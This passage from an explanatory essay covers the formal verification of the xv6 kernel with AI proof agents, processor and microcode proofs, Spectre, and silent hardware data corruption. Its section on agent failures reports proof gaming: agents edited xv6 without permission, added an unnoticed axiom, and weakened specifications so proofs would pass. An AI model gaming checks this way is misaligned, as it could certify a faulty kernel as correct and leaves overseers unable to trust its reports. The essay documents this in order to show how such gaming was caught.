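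The theorem is about the compiled bytes, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but the agents had to prove that the compiler's shortcuts work. For example, xv6 divides a number by 360, and that number is always a multiple of 360. The compiler replaced this with a division by 8 and a multiplication by a huge constant. Because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around, that multiplication has the same effect here as dividing by 45.

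In the small assembly-code experiment described earlier, AI models could prove only tiny functions correct. The xv6 project got much further, probably in large part because two experts had designed a framework for the agents to work in.

### What "echo hello world" involves

The kernel's invariants are hard to interpret, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved a theorem about what appears on the screen. If the user types *echo hello world*, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages, for example when it runs out of memory.

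Even this simple command depends on most of the kernel. The first program has to start the shell, which reads the line and requests a new process from the kernel. The kernel has to find *echo* on the disk, load it, set up its page table and pass it the two words. Meanwhile, timer interrupts may move the process from one core to another. If a fault in any of these steps could lead to any other output, the theorem would be false.

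The October version also covers files and connected commands. In an example from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, and a search of the file then prints "again". If the user overwrites the shell program with `echo xx > /sh`, the theorem allows any output from then on, even after a restart, but the kernel's own invariants still hold.

Anyone who wants to know exactly what the console theorem states has to read 4,627 lines of definitions and the instruction set model, which is about 21,000 lines of Rocq. This is much less than 1.6 million lines of proof, but it leaves far more room for mistakes than the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

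### Thirteen bugs

The work exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one in its search program *grep*, one in the official RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean. Ten bugs in 6,657 lines is about 1.5 per 1,000 lines, within the range of one to three that Heiser cites as a rule of thumb. At the same rate, a system with 20 million lines would have about 30,000 bugs.

One kernel bug could make a slot for a file on the disk unusable until the next restart. When the last process using a deleted file finished with it, the kernel marked the slot as free and released its lock before lowering the slot's count of users. Before the count was lowered, a second process could create a new file in the slot and delete it. The kernel would then fail to free the slot because the count still included the first process. A test would find the bug only if the second process created and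 deleted its file within this short interval.

Another bug could make the processor run instructions from the wrong program. Processors keep copies of recent instructions, and RISC-V does not require them to update these copies when memory changes. If the kernel loaded a new program into memory that an old one had used, the processor could still run some of the old instructions. This behaviour occurred on a physical RISC-V board but not in QEMU, the emulator on which xv6's developers had done all their testing. The September version of the hardware model also omitted it, so that version of the proof could not have exposed the bug.

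The bug in the official RISC-V model involved page tables. When a program uses a piece of memory, the processor can record this in the page-table entry. The model did so without checking whether the entry was still valid. If another core had just removed the entry, the write restored it, and a program could regain access to memory that the kernel had taken back. The model's developers agreed that this was an error. Chips do not necessarily have the same fault, and the next section covers how well they match the model.

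### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem restricts which outputs the kernel can produce but does not guarantee that it produces any, so a kernel that hangs forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. They also required the kernel to take locks in a fixed order. In practice, this prevents two cores from waiting forever for each other's spinlocks, but the theorem does not guarantee the absence of such deadlocks.

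The proof also does not show that programs cannot read each other's secrets.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the proof | 8,500 lines of C at first | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Human effort | 11 person-years at first | 102 days for two people |
| Cores | one | eight |
| Start-up code and assembly | assumed correct | proved |
| File system and drivers | outside the kernel and its proof | proved |
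| Devices that write to memory | assumed harmless | disk controller modelled |
| Leaks between programs | ruled out, except through timing | not covered |

The memory model is simplified too. It allows a core to see another core's changes late and to read memory out of order. The RISC-V standard permits other kinds of reordering, and the theorem does not cover chips that use them.

The hardware model is part of the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested it by running 77 short programs and comparing the results with QEMU, a physical board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, such as a register that listed a feature xv6 does not use. Others were more serious. For example, the modelled disk controller carried out requests in order, but QEMU's sometimes reordered them, so the researchers had to change the model and repair the driver's proof. The tests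 also showed that the first memory model was too simple. Since the researchers ran only 77 programs, there are probably more discrepancies.

The proof checker is less of a concern, because an agent later ported the whole development from Rocq to Lean. A soundness bug in one checker would be unlikely to explain the result. The Lean version was about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check.

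### How the agents failed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In many, they just told an agent to finish a particular proof. Agents did this well but were bad at choosing the concepts to build a proof on. In the file system, for instance, the agents described every operation in terms of the bytes in disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The proofs succeeded only once the researchers made the agents define files and directories first.

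Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a proof. One agent, assigned to prove that the kernel stays safe whatever instructions a user's program runs, began working through the possible instructions and memory contents and showed no sign of finishing. After several days, the researchers would stop the agent, discard its work and start again with a more precise goal. In three cases they needed three attempts. The researchers partly blame themselves, because they had not fully understood the problems when they assigned them.

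Agents also made proofs pass in ways that could have hidden a bug. One agent had to prove that no other process could interfere while the kernel was setting up a new file. In one attempt, it changed xv6 itself to make the proof easier, but it had no permission to change the official copy. In another, it added an axiom, which the researchers found because an automatic report listed everything the main theorem assumed. The original claim could not be proved because of the bug with the lost slot, which the agent had not noticed. Without the report, the project could have ended with a proof that a faulty kernel was correct.

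Automatically listing the axioms behind a proof does not reveal whether the theorem was badly chosen. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the notes on finished tasks, and it replied that crash safety was not finished. Rocq had accepted the proof because the theorem was true as written. But the theorem assumed that the machine had a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart, so it did not cover file operations interrupted by a power failure. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it.

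Kaashoek and Zeldovich also gave each kernel function separate files for its specification and its proof, because agents had been weakening specifications to make proofs easier. They regularly replaced agents with fresh ones, which had to explain the state of the project before continuing. This often revealed assumptions that the previous agent had never mentioned.

### Design review by several agents

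When the researchers switched to a more realistic memory model, one agent got stuck on the part of the kernel that keeps disk blocks in memory. For about two days it kept revising its design and finding new problems. Telling it to step back and rethink did not help.

The researchers then asked a second agent to read all the design documents and failed attempts and propose a better plan. It quickly found several deep flaws, and a third agent found more. The three passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours. They also wrote the main definitions and theorem statements in Rocq, without the proofs, so that Rocq could at least check that the parts fitted together. The first agent then completed the work in about two hours. The same approach later worked on a harder part of the file system, though it took more rounds.

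This is weak evidence because it comes from only two examples with no comparison group. It also fits poorly with the studies of code review, where a fresh session or a different model helped little. One possible explanation is that the first agent was stuck on a bad plan, which is the problem a newcomer should help with most. Reviewing a design before writing the proofs also saves time, since each attempt to test a specification change by redoing the proofs took about an hour.

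### From xv6 to Linux

Heiser's "tens of millions" of lines is only a rough figure for mainstream systems such as Linux. If Linux has 20 million lines, it is about 3,000 times the size of xv6. In the best case, the work would grow in proportion:

| | xv6 | Linux, if effort grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 1.6 million | 4.8 billion |
| Time for two people | 102 days | more than 800 years |
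| Prompts from people | 6,058 | 18 million |
| One complete check on the same computer | 81 minutes | about 170 days |
| Claude subscriptions | under $3,000 | under $9 million |

The cost seems affordable, although the subscription price probably understates the cost of processing 174 billion input tokens. More computers would shorten the checking. The main problem is the human work, unless agents become much better at choosing concepts and specifications.

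The real effort could be far greater than the figures in the table. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which would multiply these figures by a further factor of up to 3,000. Dividing the system into independent parts reduces this growth. The xv6 proof already does this, because each function's proof uses only the specifications of the functions it calls. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, since one change can affect many files. This problem would probably be worse in a larger kernel.

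Some factors would make Linux easier to verify than the table suggests. About 265,000 lines of the xv6 proof are not specific to xv6, so a proof of another RISC-V kernel could reuse much of them. Any one computer also needs only a fraction of Linux's code, because much of it supports hardware that the computer does not have. But Linux is harder to verify line for line, partly because it changes some of its own instructions while running, whereas the xv6 proof relies on the kernel's code staying fixed.

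A proof about bytes also needs repair after every change to the kernel, because even a small edit can move addresses throughout the compiled file. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Updates took under 2% of the agents' time for xv6, but they could be a serious problem for Linux, because Linux changes every day and the work per update probably depends on the size of the whole kernel as well as the size of the edit.

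Verifying all of Linux this way therefore looks unrealistic for now, but a kernel ten times the size of xv6 seems plausible. Another option is to build a system from small, separately verified parts on seL4. Heiser's group takes this approach with LionsOS, and most components in one of its example systems have fewer than 500 lines. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, so a faulty driver cannot corrupt the rest of the system. If the device writes directly to memory, this protection depends on the hardware restrictions that seL4's proofs do not yet cover.

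## Microcode and processor design

Proofs about machine code, such as the one for xv6, assume that each instruction does what the instruction set model describes. This is true only if the processor implements the model correctly, and processors are complicated designs with bugs of their own.

### How a processor carries out an instruction

A processor reads the bytes of the next instruction from memory and decodes them, which means working out the operation and the data it applies to. In x86, the instruction set of most Intel and AMD processors, an instruction is 1 to 15 bytes long. The processor then translates the instruction into one or more *micro-operations*, simpler steps that its circuits can carry out directly. It runs each one when its inputs are ready, often out of order, then records the results in the original order.

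A common instruction may need only one micro-operation. A more complicated instruction starts a small program written in *microcode*, which the chip stores in read-only memory. Microcode also starts up the processor and runs some of its security features.

Goel, Slobodova and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations*, describe an example from Centaur, a Texas company that designed x86 processors. The instruction SHRD shifts one register to the right and fills the gap with bits from another. Suppose the shift is 16 bits, the first register holds 0123 4567 89AB CDEF and the second ends in 7788. (These are hexadecimal numbers, in which four digits make up 16 bits.) Centaur's microcode works roughly like this:

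1. Copy the last 16 bits of the second register, 7788.
2. Shift the first register right and then left again, which leaves 0123 4567 89AB 0000.
3. Combine the two to get 0123 4567 89AB 7788.
4. Rotate the result right by 16 bits, which moves the last four digits to the front: 7788 0123 4567 89AB.

The real routine needs at least 14 micro-operations, partly because it has to work for every shift distance, including zero.

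### What it takes to prove a processor correct

The goal is to prove the following for every instruction b and every machine state s, meaning every possible content of the registers and memory:

result of b in state s on the processor = result of b in state s in the instruction set model.

The left side comes from the circuit design, which engineers write in a hardware description language. The theorem therefore covers the design but not manufacturing faults in individual chips. It also relies on the model, which can be wrong, as the xv6 project found for RISC-V.

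Goel and colleagues divided the proof into three parts. They had to prove that the decoder interprets every byte sequence correctly and rejects illegal ones, that each micro-operation meets its own specification, and that the whole sequence of micro-operations for an instruction, including any microcode, produces the same result as the model.

Centaur used ACL2, a proof assistant whose definitions also run as ordinary programs. For most micro-operations, a tool ran the circuit design with variables in place of numbers, which produced a large logical formula. A SAT solver then looked for an input on which the circuit and the specification differed. Centaur proved about 600 micro-operations correct this way. About 10% of operations, such as division and square roots, still needed human help.

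Microcode often contains loops, and the solver alone cannot handle a loop of unknown length. Davis, Slobodova and Swords (2014), in *Microcode Verification*, use the example of a loop that fills an area of memory with zeros. Each pass stores a zero, moves the address forward by 8 bytes and lowers a counter by one. They prove what an ordinary pass does and what the last pass does, then use induction to show that a loop starting with the counter at n writes n zeros, moves the address forward by 8n bytes and leaves the counter at zero. They can then use this result in proofs of larger routines without analyzing the loop again.

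Using this method, Davis and colleagues verified a 54-instruction routine that divides a 128-bit number by a 64-bit one, and an 800-line program that decompresses data when the processor starts. The proofs use the same microcode image as the chip, and many of the micro-operations in them have specifications that Centaur had already proved against the circuits. But the microcode model leaves out the machinery for running micro-operations out of order, so people have to trust that this machinery always gives each micro-operation the right inputs.

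By 2019, Centaur was close to finishing the proofs for the decoder and the execution circuits. It had proved only a small subset of about 3,400 instruction variants from start to finish, and had not covered memory access, scheduling or interactions between instructions. Centaur still found bugs that checking each micro-operation separately would have missed. For example, one variant of a vector instruction ignored the register that selects which elements to change.

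### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave a wrong result for 1 / 824,633,702,441. The Pentium divided numbers by a form of long division that produces one digit at a time, each between −2 and 2. It chose each digit by looking up the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor in a table with 2,048 entries. Later digits can correct for a digit that is slightly wrong, but five entries contained 0 instead of 2, and the method cannot recover from an error that large.

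Intel blamed a faulty script for the five missing entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) instead concludes, from a microscope study of the chip, that a mathematical mistake left out 16 entries, 11 of which had no effect. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of slides on formal verification at Intel, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug could then cost $12 billion.

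According to Intel, the bug affected only one in 9 billion values. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding it. Testing is especially hard before a chip exists, because simulating a whole processor is slow. For the later Core i7, the simulation ran at two or three clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished chip. All the simulations on a large server farm added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on the real chip, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*.

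Intel's first concerted effort to prove floating-point circuits correct was a research project on the Pentium Pro, the Pentium's successor. With the Pentium 4, this work became part of ordinary product development. For the Core i7, Intel made formal verification the main check on the *execution cluster*, the part of the processor that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of micro-operation. It stopped the usual large-scale random testing of that part. The proofs took about 20 person-years, roughly as many as the first verification of seL4, and the team was about as large as a typical testing team.

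Three bugs in the execution cluster still reached the first manufactured samples, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for production. One got through because the specification was incomplete, and another because nobody had yet verified that piece of logic. In the third, the cluster correctly followed an internal protocol, but the protocol produced the wrong kind of error signal. None of the three got past a completed proof against a correct specification. The cluster had fewer such bugs than any other part of the processor, although arithmetic circuits suit formal verification unusually well.

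### Secret designs and microcode updates

People who buy an Intel or AMD processor cannot repeat any of this work, because the designs are secret. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) identifies only one Intel design with public microcode, Goldmont. The official description of x86 is also a problem because it consists of prose and pseudocode, whereas Arm has published a machine-readable formal model of its instruction set. Academics have written formal models of x86, but neither Intel nor AMD has adopted one, according to Reineke's *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026).

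A proof about microcode may also stop applying after the chip is sold. Manufacturers can't change a chip's read-only memory, but they can fix bugs without replacing the chip by sending out updates that replace some of its routines. The computer's firmware or operating system loads the update each time the machine starts, and the processor checks the manufacturer's digital signature before accepting it. Centaur's proofs usually still worked after everyday changes to the design, so a manufacturer could probably verify most updates again with little work, but the owner has to take the update on trust.

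The signature check can also fail. In early 2025, researchers at Google disclosed a weakness in how several generations of AMD processors checked signatures, which let an attacker with full control of the operating system load microcode that AMD had not approved. Such microcode can change what instructions do, and proofs that rely on the instruction set model would then not apply to that machine. AMD released fixes.

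Microcode can also cause harm even when every instruction gives the right result. In 2024, Intel traced crashes in some of its desktop processors to excessive voltage, caused partly by faulty microcode. Intel released updates to prevent further damage, but these could not repair chips that had already worn out. A standard instruction set model does not include voltage, so even a complete proof of the theorem above would not have ruled out this failure.

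### Spectre and leakage contracts

The model says nothing about time either. *Spectre*, a family of attacks that researchers published in 2018, uses this gap to steal secrets from processors that compute everything correctly. Suppose a program reads entry number *i* of a list, but only after checking that *i* is within the list. Then it uses the value it read as a position in a second list:

1. The attacker supplies an *i* that is too large. To save time, the processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads ahead, beyond the end of the first list, where there is a secret.
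2. It uses the secret as a position in the second list. This copies the memory at that position into the *cache*, a small, fast memory on the chip.
3. The check fails, and the processor cancels the results of both reads, but the copy stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times later reads to find out which position is in the cache, and this reveals the secret.

Every register ends up with the value that the instruction set model requires, so a proof of correct results would not exclude this attack.

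A *leakage contract* lists what each instruction may reveal through timing. In Reineke's example, a simple processor takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles for any other division. A contract that allows division to reveal the divisor is correct for this processor, but one that allows it to reveal only the number being divided is incorrect, because the timing depends on the divisor.

Running a program under a contract produces a list of everything the contract allows it to reveal. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs with the same list, starting from the same cache contents and other hidden state, also look the same to the attacker. The programmer must ensure that no secret affects the list. If the processor also satisfies the contract, the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. KyberSlash, the flaw in which a division took longer for some secret values, was a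 failure on the programmer's side.

So far, researchers have proved such contracts only for fairly simple open-source processors. For commercial chips, they run pairs of inputs that should look identical under a contract and compare the results. They have found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. Intel and Arm offer a mode in which certain instructions take the same time regardless of their data, but it does not rule out leaks like Spectre, which exploit speculative execution.

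### The Granite proof

In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) prove in Rocq that a processor computes correctly and leaks no more information than its contract allows. The processor implements a small part of the RISC-V instruction set, but it executes speculatively at branches and accepts interrupts.

Combining the two properties is difficult because an ordinary correctness proof might allow the processor to respond to an interrupt at any time. A processor could then respond immediately if a bit of the secret key is 1 and wait if it is 0. Every result would be correct, but the timing would reveal the key.

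Granite prevents this with a *shadow* copy of the processor, which exists only in the proof. The shadow starts with dummy values instead of secrets. Whenever the contract allows something to leak, such as the address of a memory access, the shadow receives it. Lau and colleagues prove that the real processor and the shadow always have the same timing. Since the shadow never contains any other secrets, the real processor's timing cannot reveal them.

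The proof exposed a mistake in the contract. On an interrupt, the processor jumps to an address in a special register, so anything a program writes there can affect timing. The original contract did not list this as a leak, and the proof failed until Lau and colleagues added it.

They then compiled Salsa20, an encryption program, with a standard compiler and ran an automatic check on the machine code. The combined theorem states that the processor's timing while running this program does not depend on the key or the message. It does not state that Salsa20 encrypts correctly. The remaining trusted base consists of:

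- Rocq's proof checker;
- simplified models of the memory and the outside world, and a definition of what an attacker can observe;
- a 200-line program that prints the design in SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language.

The compiler does not have to be trusted, because the check works on machine code. For this theorem, the contract does not have to be trusted either, because a mistake in it would have made one of the two proofs fail or would not matter. The theorem does not cover power consumption or physical attacks, and the memory model assumes that response times depend only on public information. Caches were central to Spectre, so a verified memory system would be an important next step.

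### Open processors with full proofs

Open designs solve the problem of secrecy. A few research groups have connected proofs of software and hardware into a single theorem. The CakeML team did this in 2019 with Silver, a simple processor it designed. The theorem covers programs as complex as a compiler, running on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. In 2021, a group at MIT proved a complete embedded system correct, including its RISC-V processor, compiler, drivers and an application that switches a light on and off over a network.

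Both systems are tiny compared with an ordinary computer, and each has one core. Lee and Kang (2026) went much further in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*. Their design has any number of RISC-V cores, each of which can run instructions out of order. This makes memory hard to reason about. Suppose x and y are both 0, and one core writes 1 to x and then to y while another reads y and then x. The second core can get y = 1 and x = 0 if it reads x early. RISC-V allows this, but if both reads are of the same location, the second must never return an older value than the first. The processor has to detect when that might have happened and repeat the read.

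AI agents wrote most of the proof in Rocq. They also found that one of the human-written specifications allowed results that should have been impossible, and they proposed the right correction. The researchers had to help with *atomic* instructions, which read and change memory in one indivisible step. The agents' first version made the writes from these instructions wait for the core's earlier writes, but the hardware does not always make them wait.

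The proof leaves out caches, and the design lacks some standard features of fast processors. xv6 could not run on the current design because it cannot read or write single bytes. The design also lets a core's writes reach memory out of order, which the memory model in the xv6 proof probably does not allow. Connecting the two proofs would therefore require changes to both.

### AI-written circuits

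AI agents can now design whole processors. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into the complete layout of a simple RISC-V processor in 12 hours. By the paper's benchmark, the processor is about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. The agent tested its design in simulation against Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the models' training data may have included similar open-source processors. The newer version of the agent took about 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Google's AlphaEvolve has also simplified an arithmetic circuit for the company's AI chips.

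Simulation misses many faults in AI-written circuits, just as tests do in software. On one benchmark, 44.2% of AI-written designs that passed every test failed formal verification, according to a figure cited in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026).

Agents are already good at proving small circuits correct. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 63 designs, mostly for arithmetic, and it proved all of them correct in Lean. An agent without their system proved 58. Each proof covers every permitted size of a circuit, such as an adder for numbers of any length, whereas the usual industry tools check one size at a time. However, the agent also wrote the formal specifications from English descriptions. The researchers compared the specifications and the Lean versions of the circuits with the originals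 only at small sizes, so they could have missed mistakes that appear only at larger sizes.

Other tools have AI write *assertions*, short statements about a circuit that existing industrial software then tries to prove. *MicroAssert* (2026) points out that a proved assertion may depend on only part of the relevant logic, so its system keeps looking for parts that no proof has used. In *Will AI mess my RTL?*, Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) use assertions to record how an existing circuit behaves, so that engineers can tell if an AI later changes that behaviour by accident. Their method treats the existing circuit as correct, so if an assertion fails on it, a model rewrites the assertion. This is sensible for catching new bugs, but it would have treated the wrong entries in the original Pentium's division table as correct.

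## Physical hardware faults

A proof about a processor's design applies to a chip that matches the design exactly and never changes. Real chips can depart from it in several ways:

- *Particle strikes.* Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from the chip's packaging, can flip a stored bit. The chip itself is undamaged.
- *Manufacturing defects.* A tiny flaw can make a circuit give wrong results, sometimes only at a certain voltage or temperature or after certain other instructions. Some weak chips pass the factory's tests and start to fail weeks or months later.
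- *Ageing.* Use slowly changes the electrical properties of a chip's circuits. Designers leave safety margins for this, but the margins can run out.
- *Memory disturbance.* Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of memory cells often enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip bits there. In 2015, Google researchers used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to change page tables and take control of a computer. Even a verified kernel cannot isolate programs from each other if they can change its page tables this way.

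Many of these faults crash the machine, which at least reveals the problem. *Silent data corruption* is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without any error signal.

### Cores that compute wrong results

Most software relies on the assumption that a faulty processor will stop. Two papers from 2021 showed how often this is false. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core made a mistake when encrypting data and the reverse mistake when decrypting it, so the data looked fine on that core but came out as gibberish on any other. A round-trip test like the one for *encode* would pass on such a core.

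Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One core computed 1.1^53 as 0 instead of about 156. An application used this kind of calculation to work out the sizes of files before decompressing them. When a size came out as zero, the application skipped the file, and rows went missing from its output. The application's code was correct, and tracing such a problem to one core can take months.

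Newer figures suggest that about one chip in a thousand can corrupt data silently. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests miss, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, with no clear improvement in newer ones. Meta (2025) also reports a rate of about one in a thousand, far above the one in a million it gives for bit flips from particle strikes. Alibaba's rate is lower, at 361 per million, according to Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*.

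These figures count faulty chips, not wrong outputs, as Computer Architecture Today points out. Mitra and colleagues also measured how often chips known to be faulty produce wrong outputs. For ordinary processors, the median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or one every 51 days. The median for AI accelerators was slightly higher. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators with ten faulty ones at that median rate would produce a wrong output every four or five days. This estimate is rough because some faulty chips fail far more often than others and operators remove the ones they find.

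### How operators find bad chips

The basic way to find a defective processor is to run a calculation with a known answer, or to run the same calculation on several cores and compare the results. Google's *SiliFuzz* (2021) runs short programs generated by a fuzzer on several cores and compares their results. For one type of server at Google, tests before deployment found 12% of the known defective machines and later tests found 29%. Suspicious events such as crashes revealed another 49%, and checks inside applications found the remaining 10%.

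Crashes can help identify a faulty core because a hardware defect usually affects a single core. Google suspects a core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes and those crashes occur in several different functions. By contrast, a software bug would tend to crash the same function on any core. More than 70% of the cores Google identified this way did corrupt data.

Short tests often miss hardware defects because many defects appear only in particular circumstances. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) modified ordinary programs to run many of their instructions twice and compare the results. Even on the same faulty core, the two results often differ because the state of the rest of the chip has changed between runs. Among more than 3,000 suspect or known bad servers at Google, the method found 100 defective ones, and its checks caught 39% more than the programs'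 original checks. Only one of the servers that Vavelidou and colleagues analysed failed when they ran the faulty instruction by itself.

### Corruption during model training

Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for months, and the chips constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip can affect the whole model. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google expected it to affect Gemini's training every week or two.

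Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how these errors affect a model. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. Healthy machines gave identical results to each other, so any difference came from a hardware fault. Some faulty machines made no errors in one of the experiments, but 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on the worst machine.

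At each training step, the errors changed the *gradient*, the set of numbers that determines how training adjusts the model's weights, by only about 5% at most. But over many steps, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, even though the *loss*, the usual measure of how well training is going, stayed similar. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the loss jumped on some machines, and in some cases the errors ruined the weights completely.

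ByteDance has the most detailed data on bad chips in real training runs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten ByteDance runs that started from the same saved checkpoint. The loss jumped in at least six, often at different steps. A software bug would usually have appeared at the same step each time, so ByteDance's engineers suspected the hardware.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear, while Google mostly blames manufacturing defects, including ones that take time to show. Both causes can produce faults after a chip arrives, so testing it only then is not enough.

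Some of the defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time ByteDance repeated the calculation that had exposed them, and others did so only once in 100 million times. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, so ByteDance repeats the training steps that went wrong. Its system splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. This slows training by less than 4%, and the job can restart within an hour without the suspect machines.

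The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce results that are identical down to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. ByteDance fixes the order, which changes the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

The system has found 40 defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it detects 100% of confirmed cases, but that figure excludes faults that nobody has confirmed. It found 91% of the errors they introduced on purpose. It starts only when something looks wrong, so it could miss the gradual drift that Ma and colleagues observed.

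Other methods check for errors during normal training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors do lasting damage in the part of the model that calculates how strongly each word relates to the others. Its method always repeats that part's calculations and uses checks that need less computation elsewhere. Both methods worked well in experiments, but the models had at most about 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

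### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | typically 8 extra bits for every 64 | wrong calculations |
| Checksums from end to end | a short calculation at each end | data that was already wrong at the start |
| Doing everything twice | about 100% | identical errors in both runs |
| Checksums on matrix products | about n² steps, compared with n³ for the product | errors too small to tell from rounding; other calculations |
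| Repeating the vulnerable parts of training (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65% to 6.76% more time | some errors in the other parts |
| Self-tests built into the chip (Mitra and colleagues) | 1% of chip area, 1% of power, 3% of speed | faults that the stored tests do not trigger |
| Routine screening (Meta) | about a minute per test | faults that start between tests or need other data |

*Error-correcting memory* usually repairs one flipped bit in each group of 64 and detects two. This handles most particle strikes and makes Rowhammer harder, though attackers have sometimes got around it. It doesn't catch errors from a faulty arithmetic circuit, because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory. Zheng and colleagues found no connection between the number of memory errors a GPU reported and its silent corruption.

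A *checksum* is a short number calculated from a piece of data. If the sender calculates it before sending and the recipient recalculates it on arrival, a mismatch shows that something changed on the way. Google's database Spanner detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week, but Bacon warns in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* that some errors still get through.

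Checksums can also test a calculation, if the result has to satisfy a simple equation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training and running a language model, has this property. Take the product C = AB:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- Adding up the columns of A gives (4, 6). Multiplying this by B gives (62, 72).
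- Adding up the columns of C also gives (62, 72), as it should.

If a faulty chip computes 51 instead of 50, the second column of C adds up to 73 instead of 72, which exposes the error. A similar check on the rows shows which entry in the column is wrong. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, such a check takes about 1/4,096 as many multiplications as the product itself, although moving the data adds overhead. Matrices used in practice contain rounded numbers, so the sums never match exactly, and the check has to ignore small differences.

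Routine screening removes bad chips before they do more damage. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work. By 2022, its maintenance tests had taken about 127 years of machine time, according to Meta (2022). A chip that fails the day after a test can keep corrupting data for weeks, so screening is best combined with checks on computed results.

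### Three copies and a vote

In *triple redundancy*, three computers do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority answer. Suppose each computer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter never fails. The vote can go wrong in two ways:

- Exactly two computers are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p).
- All three are wrong, with probability p³.

The total is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 10^-4, this is about 3 × 10^-8, so tripling the hardware makes errors more than 3,000 times rarer. The formula slightly overstates the risk, because two wrong computers may give different answers. There is then no majority, and the voter can raise an alarm.

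The gain depends on the computers failing independently. If every error comes from a defect that all three share, they give the same wrong answer and the error rate is still 10^-4. Three Pentiums with the same faulty division table, for example, would have returned the same wrong quotient. Even if only 1% of each computer's errors are common to all three, the vote is wrong with a probability of about 10^-6, over 30 times the figure for fully independent errors. Adding more computers of the same kind would hardly reduce that probability.

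Running a computation three times on one core is cheaper than running it on three computers, but a defect in that core can affect all three runs. The results of Vavelidou and colleagues suggest that repeating a computation on the same core still catches many errors. Separate chips are safer, especially if they come from different manufacturers, because they are then less likely to share a design error.

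### Repeating a proof check

Tripling all of an AI company's computing would be extremely expensive, but repeating a proof check takes little computing. Even if an AI spends days searching for a proof, the finished proof is a file that any computer can recheck, often in minutes. The check should give the same answer on every working machine, so answers can be compared without allowing for rounding differences.

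Most hardware errors during a check are also harmless. They are likely to crash the checker or make it reject a valid proof, and someone can then rerun it. An error is dangerous only if it makes the checker accept an invalid proof, for example by corrupting the comparison of two statements.
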